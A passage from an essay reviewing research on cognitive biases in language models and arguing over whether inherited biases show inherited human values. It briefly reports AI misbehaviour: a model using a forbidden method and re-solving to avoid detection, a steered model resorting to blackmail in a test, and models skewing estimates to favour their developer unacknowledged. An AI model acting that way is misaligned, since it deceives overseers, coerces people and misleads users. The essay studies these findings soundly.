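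This mismatch may come from averaging the values over all 101 answers. Suppose a high anchor adds 1 to the log-probability of every answer above 50 and subtracts 1 from that of every answer below 50. If the model had initially given every answer the same probability, its estimate would rise from 50 to about 69, but the average change in log-probability would be zero. The average therefore measures whether the anchor makes percentages more probable in general, not whether it pulls the estimate towards itself.

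Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges that the method does not examine the model's internal mechanisms. The method can show that the number is a cause of the shift, but not whether the model is adjusting or averaging, because the number would cause a shift either way.

### Looking for biases in a model's activations

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B for four families of bias: sensitivity to the order of information, social stereotypes, a preference for the first answer option, and errors of judgment such as anchoring.

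To locate a bias, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that sorts a model's activations into two groups. At first, one group came from prompts that could trigger a bias and the other from prompts with an added warning to think carefully. The probe was right more than 99 percent of the time, but it had mostly learned to detect the warning. The researchers then added similarly worded guidance with opposite advice to the two groups of prompts. For example, they wrote in one version that earlier cases are often a reliable indicator of future performance, and in the other that they are not. The new probes were right 94 percent of the time for stereotypes and at least 98 percent for the other families of bias.

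The new design is fairer, but the probe may still detect the advice in the prompt instead of the model's own bias, because a model has to represent the difference between two pieces of advice to follow them. A stricter test would keep the advice the same and check whether the model's activations predict which answers will be biased.

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it works. They calculated

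h′ = h − αv,

where h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of advice, and α sets the strength of the change. The share of biased answers fell by 26 to 32 percent.

Control experiments by Huang and colleagues cast doubt on whether v represents a particular bias. Subtracting random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6 percent better. A direction learned from one family of biases lowered the bias score by an average of 0.14 for that family and 0.13 for the others. They suggest that the directions capture something many biases share. But a random direction has no special connection to bias, so perhaps almost any large enough disturbance makes a model depart from its usual answers, including the biased ones.

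Steering against judgment biases affected the models' general ability differently. Qwen's average score on 25 other benchmarks fell by 19 percentage points, as one might expect if steering disrupted the model generally. Llama's fell by less than one point, so its biases could be reduced without broad damage. Even so, the experiment did not isolate a separate internal cause for each bias.

The directions also failed to transfer between the models. A probe trained on one model did no better than chance on the other, and the two models' steering directions were almost perpendicular. The models could still represent biases in similar ways, because a position in one model's list of activations need not correspond to the same position in the other's.

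### Evidence that would point to a shared process

To show that a bias has one internal cause, researchers would have to find a pattern of activations that produces it across many wordings. For omission bias, they could look for a pattern that predicts when a model will choose inaction, using dilemmas where "yes" means acting in half of them and not acting in the other half. They could then suppress that pattern on new dilemmas. If the preference for inaction disappeared whether the model answered in words, letters or full sentences, but remained after random changes of the same size, the pattern would be a good candidate for the cause. Strengthening the pattern should also strengthen the preference, and neither change should have much effect on unrelated biases. If each answer format had its own pattern, the bias would look more like several separate habits.

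Even a single cause inside a model could differ from the cause in people, so a test should also check whether the model's errors rise and fall under the same conditions as people's. The students in Ritov and Baron's experiment accepted more risk from a vaccine when it could kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. A model whose bias comes from avoiding additional deaths should do the same, but one with a general preference for inaction should not. Suppressing the proposed cause should then remove both the difference between the two vaccine cases and the overall preference for inaction.

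Kraishan found that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring, which counts against the idea that models simply stop adjusting too early. In Jhang's tests, the strongest models showed little anchoring when told that the number was random, as one would expect if they treat anchors as hints. But those models may also have known more of the answers. A better test would give people and models the same questions and vary both the time for reasoning and the source of the number.

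Some studies compare which problems are difficult for people and for models. Lampinen and colleagues found that arguments that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict how long people took to make it. Their statistical model accounted for 87 percent of the variation in response times, versus 75 percent with Llama's uncertainty. These results go beyond matching answers, but difficulty is a coarse measure, since a complicated problem can be hard for systems that work very differently.

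The study of legal rules by Almeida and colleagues came closer to comparing processes in moral judgment. GPT-4's verdicts closely followed people's but did not depend on moral disapproval in the same way.

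## What inherited biases can and cannot show about values

Even if a model and a person made the same error by the same steps, showing that they care about the same things would take a further argument. That argument matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. If models absorb human values from text along with human errors, training on text may already have solved part of the problem. Supporters call this possibility alignment by default.

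### From human errors to human values

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), the programmer Jacob Cannell uses language models' biases as evidence that the models resemble human minds. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction, partly because he thinks artificial minds will be alien to ours. Cannell compares the training of language models to distillation, a technique in which developers train one neural network on the inputs and outputs of others until it behaves like them. Human writing is the output of human minds, so in his view a network that learns from it becomes a partial copy of them. He says this view correctly predicted that language models would share many human biases and quirks, including trouble with multiplying numbers and susceptibility to flattery. He thinks the copying defeats Yudkowsky's argument that AI will be misaligned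 by default, but doesn't strongly imply that AI will be aligned by default.

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default* (2026) makes a stronger claim about values. It argues that a system whose skill consists in using human norms may be unable to stay indifferent to them. Human writing is full of such norms. For example, a promise commits the speaker, and someone who makes an excuse admits that there was a standard to meet. A model has to represent these norms to predict such writing well. The essay's evidence is mostly humanlike misbehaviour rather than laboratory biases. In rare cases, Anthropic's Mythos model used a forbidden method to reach an answer, then solved the problem again with a permitted method to avoid detection. The essay compares such failures to the shortcuts of a desperate professional.

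The two arguments can be combined:

1. Language models reproduce human errors, though nobody set out to teach them those errors.
2. They do so because learning to predict human writing gave them humanlike ways of thinking.
3. Values shape human writing at least as much as errors do, so models acquired humanlike values in the same way.
4. Later tuning selects from what a model has already acquired and does not replace it.
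5. The aims of a finished model are therefore likely to be largely human.

Neither Cannell nor Cosmos Institute defends the full argument from errors to values. Cannell infers ways of thinking from errors, while Cosmos Institute infers values from writing and expects only partial alignment.

Language models reproduce many human biases, but they also lack some, reverse others and make errors that people don't. A reader of Cannell's post compared them to a realistic painted statue, complete with painted warts, whose inhuman nature shows when someone scratches the paint. The reader's example was a set of odd strings of text that made models behave bizarrely. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* argues that, since everyone makes errors, the useful question is which errors a system makes and in what patterns.

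### Playing a person without sharing their aims

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) challenges the inference that a model thinks like humans because it makes the same errors. Training rewards a model for predicting the mistakes writers make. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their errors and reproduce them on stage. Her performance doesn't show that she is equally error-prone.

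Yudkowsky adds that some text is harder to predict than to write. For example, a web page might list a large number followed by its two prime factors. The writer could have started with the primes and multiplied them, but a reader who sees the large number first has to factor it to predict what comes next. Because the training task is different from, and harder than, being a person, he would be surprised if models solved it by thinking as people do.

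The same objection applies to values. An actress can play a generous character convincingly without being generous. Similarly, a model that represents generosity well enough to predict what a generous person would write might use that knowledge for any purpose, or only when a prompt calls for a generous character.

Yudkowsky's critics reply that the training task doesn't determine what kind of system it produces. A commenter on his post accused him of defending the claim that models learn from a prediction task, then concluding that they are only predictors. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that this conclusion confuses two levels of description. At the level where an AI system predicts the next token, a person also predicts the next piece of sensory data. People still have aims, so having learned by prediction can't by itself prevent a model from having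 them, though it doesn't show that the model has any.

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023) offers another explanation of the shared errors. A programmer can work out what a short program will print without doing what the computer does, so good predictions don't require a similar process. Models may err as people do because they are about as good at the task as a person who isn't concentrating. This explains why a model might be wrong as often as a person, but it explains less well why both would give the same wrong answer. GPT-3-davinci-003 mostly gave the tempting wrong answer to Hagendorff and colleagues' new puzzles, whereas a system that was merely bad at puzzles would have spread its errors more widely.

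A commenter on that post thought that models do something similar to human snap judgments, and proposed an experiment. Researchers would artificially generate a somewhat predictable sequence and train both a person and an untrained network on it. If both made the same types of errors, human text could not be the cause, because the network would never have seen any. That would be good evidence for the shared-constraint explanation. The post's author replied that comparing errors would be informative but not convincing without examining the mechanisms behind them.

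Yudkowsky's comparison also suggests a way to test whether a bias is the model's own. An actress makes the errors that suit her part, so if a model only plays speakers, its biases should change with the speaker. For example, anchoring should be stronger when the prompt suggests a hurried shopper than when it suggests a professional statistician. A bias that stayed the same for both would more likely be the model's own.

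The results so far are mixed on whether models play characters as an actress would. In the study by Dash and colleagues, political personas led models to judge evidence as partisans might, which fits the comparison. But in the study by Aher and colleagues, the simulated people mostly gave exactly the right answers to questions that real people get wrong, whereas a perfect actress would have reproduced their ignorance.

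The distinction between a model and its character matters less if the character rarely changes. Tuning trains an assistant to respond similarly in most conversations, so a user who wants reliable advice may only need that character to have good values. The distinction becomes important when an unusual prompt or further training by someone else brings out a different character.

### Ways of judging and things to aim at

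Inferring a model's values from its biases also requires a link between how the model judges and what it aims at. Two financial advisers might both anchor their estimates on last year's share price, even though one wants clients to prosper and the other wants commission. Knowing that both have this bias doesn't help a client choose between them.

Anchoring and the framing effect are especially poor guides to values because their direction depends on the number or wording in the question, so they favour no particular outcome. Omission bias and in-group favouritism are more informative because the first consistently favours inaction and the second one's own group. Such a bias might itself be a value or come from one.

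*Value Leakage* (2026) describes biases that seem to come from values. It defines a model's values as preferences that reflect general principles, such as preferring outcomes that are good for the world, and infers them from the model's answers when asked or from its behavior. The values of several leading models affected their answers in ways that the user didn't want and the models didn't acknowledge. For example, when users asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned a possible investment, Claude models gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if it was in OpenAI.

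The chance that the bubble will pop doesn't depend on which company a user is thinking about, so this is a bias. It consistently favours Anthropic, because a lower estimated chance of a crash makes investing in the company look safer. Human writers in general have no reason to favour Anthropic, so the bias is a poor example of a value inherited from people. Tuning, or what the model has learned about its own developer, seems a more likely source. *Value Leakage* doesn't claim that the models pursue these values in other settings. But the finding shows that biases and values can't always be studied separately, because a strong enough preference about an outcome can distort a judgment of fact.

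Models also need to tell values from biases when they learn from people. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, summarised his work with Rebecca Gorman, in which they argue that it is better for AI systems to learn human preferences labelled as preferences than human biases labelled as biases. Training a model to predict text supplies neither label, because it rewards the model in the same way for predicting a sentence in which someone worries about a sick friend and one in which someone overestimates the danger of flying.

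Human writing contains some clues about which of their own tendencies people endorse. People regret having panicked and warn each other about misleading prices, but they seldom regret caring about their friends. A model could learn to make this distinction, which would be closer to learning human values than copying the tendencies would be. A model that learned it well might show fewer human biases than one that learned it badly, so the presence of human errors would be a poor measure of how much a model had learned about what people value.

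### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) distinguish strong from weak value alignment. Strong alignment requires abilities such as understanding people's intentions and reasoning about whether their actions will have the effects they want. Khamassi and colleagues think AI systems need these abilities to recognise when a situation puts human values at risk. A model that had only learned which answers people approve of might do well on familiar dilemmas and still miss the risk in a new one.

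Understanding alone isn't enough for good values either. A con artist can understand trust very well and use that understanding to cheat people. Cosmos Institute concedes that modelling norms differs from being subject to them, and that an actor who plays a saint and a villain with equal skill isn't a saint. It replies that tuning can draw on the whole range of human norms the model has absorbed. That is plausible, but it makes the finished assistant's values depend heavily on which of the norms in human text tuning selects.

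The essay cites two pieces of evidence that models take more than knowledge from text. In a March 2026 comparison, base models predicted people's decisions in repeated strategic games better than tuned models did, by a ratio of nearly ten to one. The tuned models did better in single-round games. The essay suggests that base models keep a wide range of human behaviour and that tuning narrows it towards accepted norms. But base models are trained to predict what people write, so their success shows that they know how people behave, but not whether they would choose to behave that way.

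The other evidence is stronger because it involves an intervention. Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appear in situations a person would find emotional, and traced them to the first stage of training. When researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate", the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test. A pattern learned largely from human text therefore affected what the model did as well as what it could describe. A defender of the actress comparison could answer that the change made the model play a desperate character, but this would make little difference to the person being blackmailed.

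### Inheriting bad values as well as good ones

This example also shows that models can inherit bad values along with good ones, since human writing records cruelty and deceit as well as kindness. Cosmos Institute accepts that models "inherit all of us", and Cannell likewise says that advanced AI is dangerous because people are. Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful biases are an inevitable result of how developers currently design these models. If he is right, nobody can expect these models to learn only the admirable parts of human writing.

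People also don't agree on a single set of "human values." The Llama and Gemma reward models studied by Christian and colleagues kept different leanings after identical training on people's preferences, and the researchers concluded that choosing a base model is as much a choice about values as about performance. The result supports the claim that tuning does not fully replace what a model has already acquired. But if two models can inherit different priorities, a user can't predict a model's priorities just from knowing that they were inherited.

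Tuning may also add biases, not just select among those learned in pretraining. The chat version of Llama 3.1 showed a strong omission bias that its base model did not, so some humanlike preferences in assistants may not come from the pretraining text.

Alignment by default may also fit almost any result. If good behaviour reflects inherited norms and bad behaviour reflects inherited human weakness, only very alien behaviour would count against the view. Cosmos Institute anticipates a similar objection and names two observations that would refute the view. One is that the framing of a prompt makes no difference to how humanlike a base model's behaviour is. This is a weak test, because any model that predicts text well will respond to the prompt, whatever its values.

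The other would be that tuning could align an agent trained without human data as easily as it aligns a language model. This is a better test, but it is difficult to run. Even if the language model proved much easier to align, that might be because it already understood what people were asking for. Similarly, a new employee who speaks the language is easier to train, whether or not they share the company's values.

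### Omission bias as an error or a moral view

Whether omission bias is an error or a value depends on whether killing is worse than letting die, which is still disputed. Consequentialists judge actions only by their results, so they think that someone who lets five people die to avoid killing one has made a mistake, and that a model that prefers inaction has picked up a human weakness. But if doing harm is worse than allowing it, the model may have picked up part of ordinary morality.

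*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) somewhat supports reading the preference as a value. It describes consequentialism as an artificial doctrine that took thousands of years to invent and that people almost never follow. It attributes this to how the human mind works, not merely to irrationality. If so, a theory of human values that treated every departure from consequentialism as a mistake would leave out much of what people care about.

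A description of how people decide can't show that they are right to decide that way. Probability theory took a very long time to invent and feels unnatural to most people, yet it gives the right answer to the Linda problem. Someone who accepts such a description can still think people ought to care less about the difference between acting and not acting.

One common defence of the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it is that it leaves people free to live their own lives. A duty to prevent every harm they could would leave them little time or money for anything else, whereas a duty not to cause harm is much easier to combine with personal projects. This defence doesn't obviously apply to a language model, which has no money or free time to give up, but it may apply to the person the model is advising. A model could therefore have a good reason to respect the distinction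 when it gives advice, and a weaker one when it acts by itself.

Part of the models' behaviour is hard to defend on either view. The moral distinction between doing and allowing is about harm, so it gives a driver a reason not to swerve into a bystander but no reason to avoid calling an ambulance. Dolan reports that models favoured inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so their preference seems broader than the moral view that might justify it. No theory of doing and allowing supports reversing one's advice when a question is reworded so that "no" means something different, as most of the models did.

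The models showed stronger omission bias than people did, and the meaning of this result also depends on whether the bias is an error or a value. If it is an error, as on the consequentialist reading, the models showed a human error to a greater degree. If it is a value, they gave too much weight to a consideration that people balance against others, such as the number of lives at stake. People who share a value can still disagree about nearly every difficult case if they weigh it differently.

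### Biases as a good use of limited resources

A bias can also arise without any inheritance, from the limits on what a system can compute. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths develop this idea for people. Lieder later worked with Cheung on the omission-bias study. Traditional theories of rationality ask which answer is best. Lieder and Griffiths ask which way of finding an answer is best, given what it costs to think. The ideal procedure h is the one that maximises

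expected value of the answer from h − expected cost of using h.

They and their colleagues have explained anchoring as a trade-off in which each adjustment improves the estimate but takes time. Suppose that an anchor is 40 points from the best estimate and that each adjustment halves the remaining distance. The table shows the remaining error plus a time penalty, which is 3 points per adjustment for someone in a hurry and 1 point for someone with more time.

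| Adjustments | Remaining error | Total at 3 points per step | Total at 1 point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | **14** | 8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 16.25 | **6.25** |
| 6 | 0.63 | 18.63 | 6.63 |

The person in a hurry should stop after three steps, with an error of 5 points towards the anchor. With more time, they should take five steps, which reduces the error to 1.25 points. In both cases, removing the remaining bias would take more time than the extra accuracy is worth. Unlike a list of biases, the theory therefore predicts which errors people should make and when those errors should shrink.

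Language models have limits too. A model can do only a fixed amount of computation before each token, so writing out intermediate steps lets it do more. This limit fits the results on the bat-and-ball puzzles better than it fits Kraishan's results on anchoring. Models also don't share every human limit, as Centaur's memory for digits shows.

Resource-rational analysis also helps separate biases from values. In the formula, what a system cares about determines the value of an answer, while many biases arise because thinking takes time and effort. Two systems with similar limits could use the same shortcut to pursue opposite goals. During the first stage of training, the only goal is to predict text, so a shortcut that a model acquires there must have helped with prediction, whether or not it would help with anything the writers wanted.

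Biases and values aren't completely separate, because what is at stake affects which errors are worth making. A smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast can still be well designed, because a false alarm is only a nuisance, while a missed fire can kill. People may likewise pay too much attention to threats because they have more to lose by missing one. If ChatGPT learned from people to keep the warning about sprained ankles in its summary, it picked up a trace of what matters to them, though that is still far from caring about them.

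### Which biases are reasonable

Other defenders of limited reasoners question whether all the alleged biases are faults. Researchers in the bounded rationality tradition think psychologists have a "bias bias", a habit of seeing errors where people are behaving sensibly. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Thorstad, 2024) applies this tradition to language models, and Thorstad is cautiously optimistic about them too. He defends them against three accusations: that background knowledge distorts their conditional reasoning, that they rely on easily recalled information when identifying drug interactions, and that they anchor on existing material when writing code.

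Such defences are easy to imagine. Someone who asks for help with a half-written program usually wants the result to resemble the existing code, so a model is often right to stay close to it. Background knowledge is useful whenever a premise might be false, which is most of the time in ordinary life. And if two drugs rarely interact, a model that hesitates to report an interaction without clear evidence may be taking proper account of how rare interactions are.

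Thorstad doesn't defend every bias. He accepts Talboy and Fuller's (2023) evidence that models reproduce the framing effect in the disease problem, and he judges that effect undesirable.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, are more sympathetic to framing. In their example, most people prefer a treatment with 90 percent survival to one with 10 percent mortality, although the results are identical. They point out that a physician may choose a positive or negative description with the available alternatives in mind, which gives the patient some guidance in deciding.

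The disagreement partly depends on who chose the words. A physician who could have used either description may convey an opinion by choosing one, and a patient who responds to that choice is using information. The wording conveys no opinion if an experimenter assigned it at random. A model usually can't tell which situation it is in, which partly excuses its answer to a single prompt but doesn't make the answer correct in an experiment where both descriptions state the same outcomes in full.

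Dentella and colleagues also argue that removing a bias isn't neutral. In their example, a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn left and hit only one. A car biased towards inaction will carry on, which isn't neutral either. But a developer who corrects the bias has to decide what the car should do instead, and so has to take a side on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Dentella and colleagues consider keeping only the biases that work well in practice, but note that someone must then decide what counts as working well, and that the answer may differ between cultures and situations.

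Their argument doesn't show that all debiasing is equally contentious. Developers don't need a view about which advice is right to make a model give the same advice whether "no" means acting or not acting, but they do need one to choose which advice it should give.

These disputes make it harder to argue from biases to values. The more reasonable a bias is, the weaker it is as evidence of human influence, because a system could arrive at it without copying people, just as it could arrive at a correct answer. Clear errors, such as the framing effect and the jump at a p-value of 0.05, are better evidence of influence but reveal little about a model's values. Omission bias reveals more about values, but a model might adopt it for respectable reasons, such as a philosopher's argument or a company's guidelines. The biases that best show inheritance are therefore mostly not the ones that would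 show inherited values.

### How far a finding should change one's mind

A simple calculation shows how much a result can support value transmission over text regularity. Suppose for the moment that one of the two explanations is true and that each is equally likely at the start. By Bayes' rule, the probability of value transmission after a finding is

P(finding if value transmission) / [P(finding if value transmission) + P(finding if text regularity)].

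Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers here are illustrative. If a finding has a probability of 0.9 under value transmission and 0.8 under text regularity, it raises the probability of value transmission only from 0.5 to 0.9 / 1.7, or about 0.53. GPT-3's usual human mistake on the Linda problem is a finding of this kind, because a model that had only absorbed the textbooks would probably make it too. The tendency to write nicer sentences after "We are" than after "They are" is another, because the same tendency is common in the text that models learn from.

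If a finding has a probability of 0.8 under value transmission and 0.3 under text regularity, and the two explanations start out equally likely, the finding raises the probability of value transmission to 0.8 / 1.1, or 0.73. Familiar phrases alone should be unlikely to produce such a finding. One candidate is GPT-4o's distinction between the lever and footbridge cases, though both stories are so famous that 0.3 may be too low. Another is the preference for inaction that remained when Cheung and colleagues rewrote their dilemmas.

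The same experiment also produced evidence against value transmission, because most models changed their decisions when the meanings of "yes" and "no" changed. Suppose this result had a probability of 0.2 under value transmission and 0.6 under text regularity. By itself, it would lower belief in value transmission from 0.5 to 0.25. Together, the two results give odds of (0.8 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.6) = 0.89, or a probability of 0.47. Someone who knew only about the preference for inaction would arrive at 0.73, which is far too high.

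Many weak findings can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Even then, it would take nine findings that each have a probability of 0.9 if a hypothesis is true and 0.8 if it is false to outweigh one with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. If a model learned the usual answers to nine famous experiments from the same textbooks, the later results add almost nothing to the first. A long list of replicated biases can therefore look like stronger evidence than it is.

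The calculation also changes when the shared-constraint explanation is included. Suppose all three explanations start with a probability of one third, and a finding has a probability of 0.8 under value transmission, 0.3 under text regularity and 0.8 under shared constraints. Belief bias on newly written arguments might be such a finding. The probability of value transmission then rises only to 0.8 / 1.9, or 0.42, and so does the probability of shared constraints. In reality, more than one explanation can be true, either for different biases or as joint causes of the same one.

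Even a probability of 0.73 applies only to the claim that a humanlike disposition produced the bias. Concluding that the model has human values also requires that the disposition is an aim, not just a way of judging, and that other human values came with it. If each of these two claims has a probability of one half, the chance that all three are true is 0.73 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.18, up from 0.125 before the finding. Someone who thinks that values come as a package would put the last probability higher, but would need evidence for that view, which no single bias can provide.
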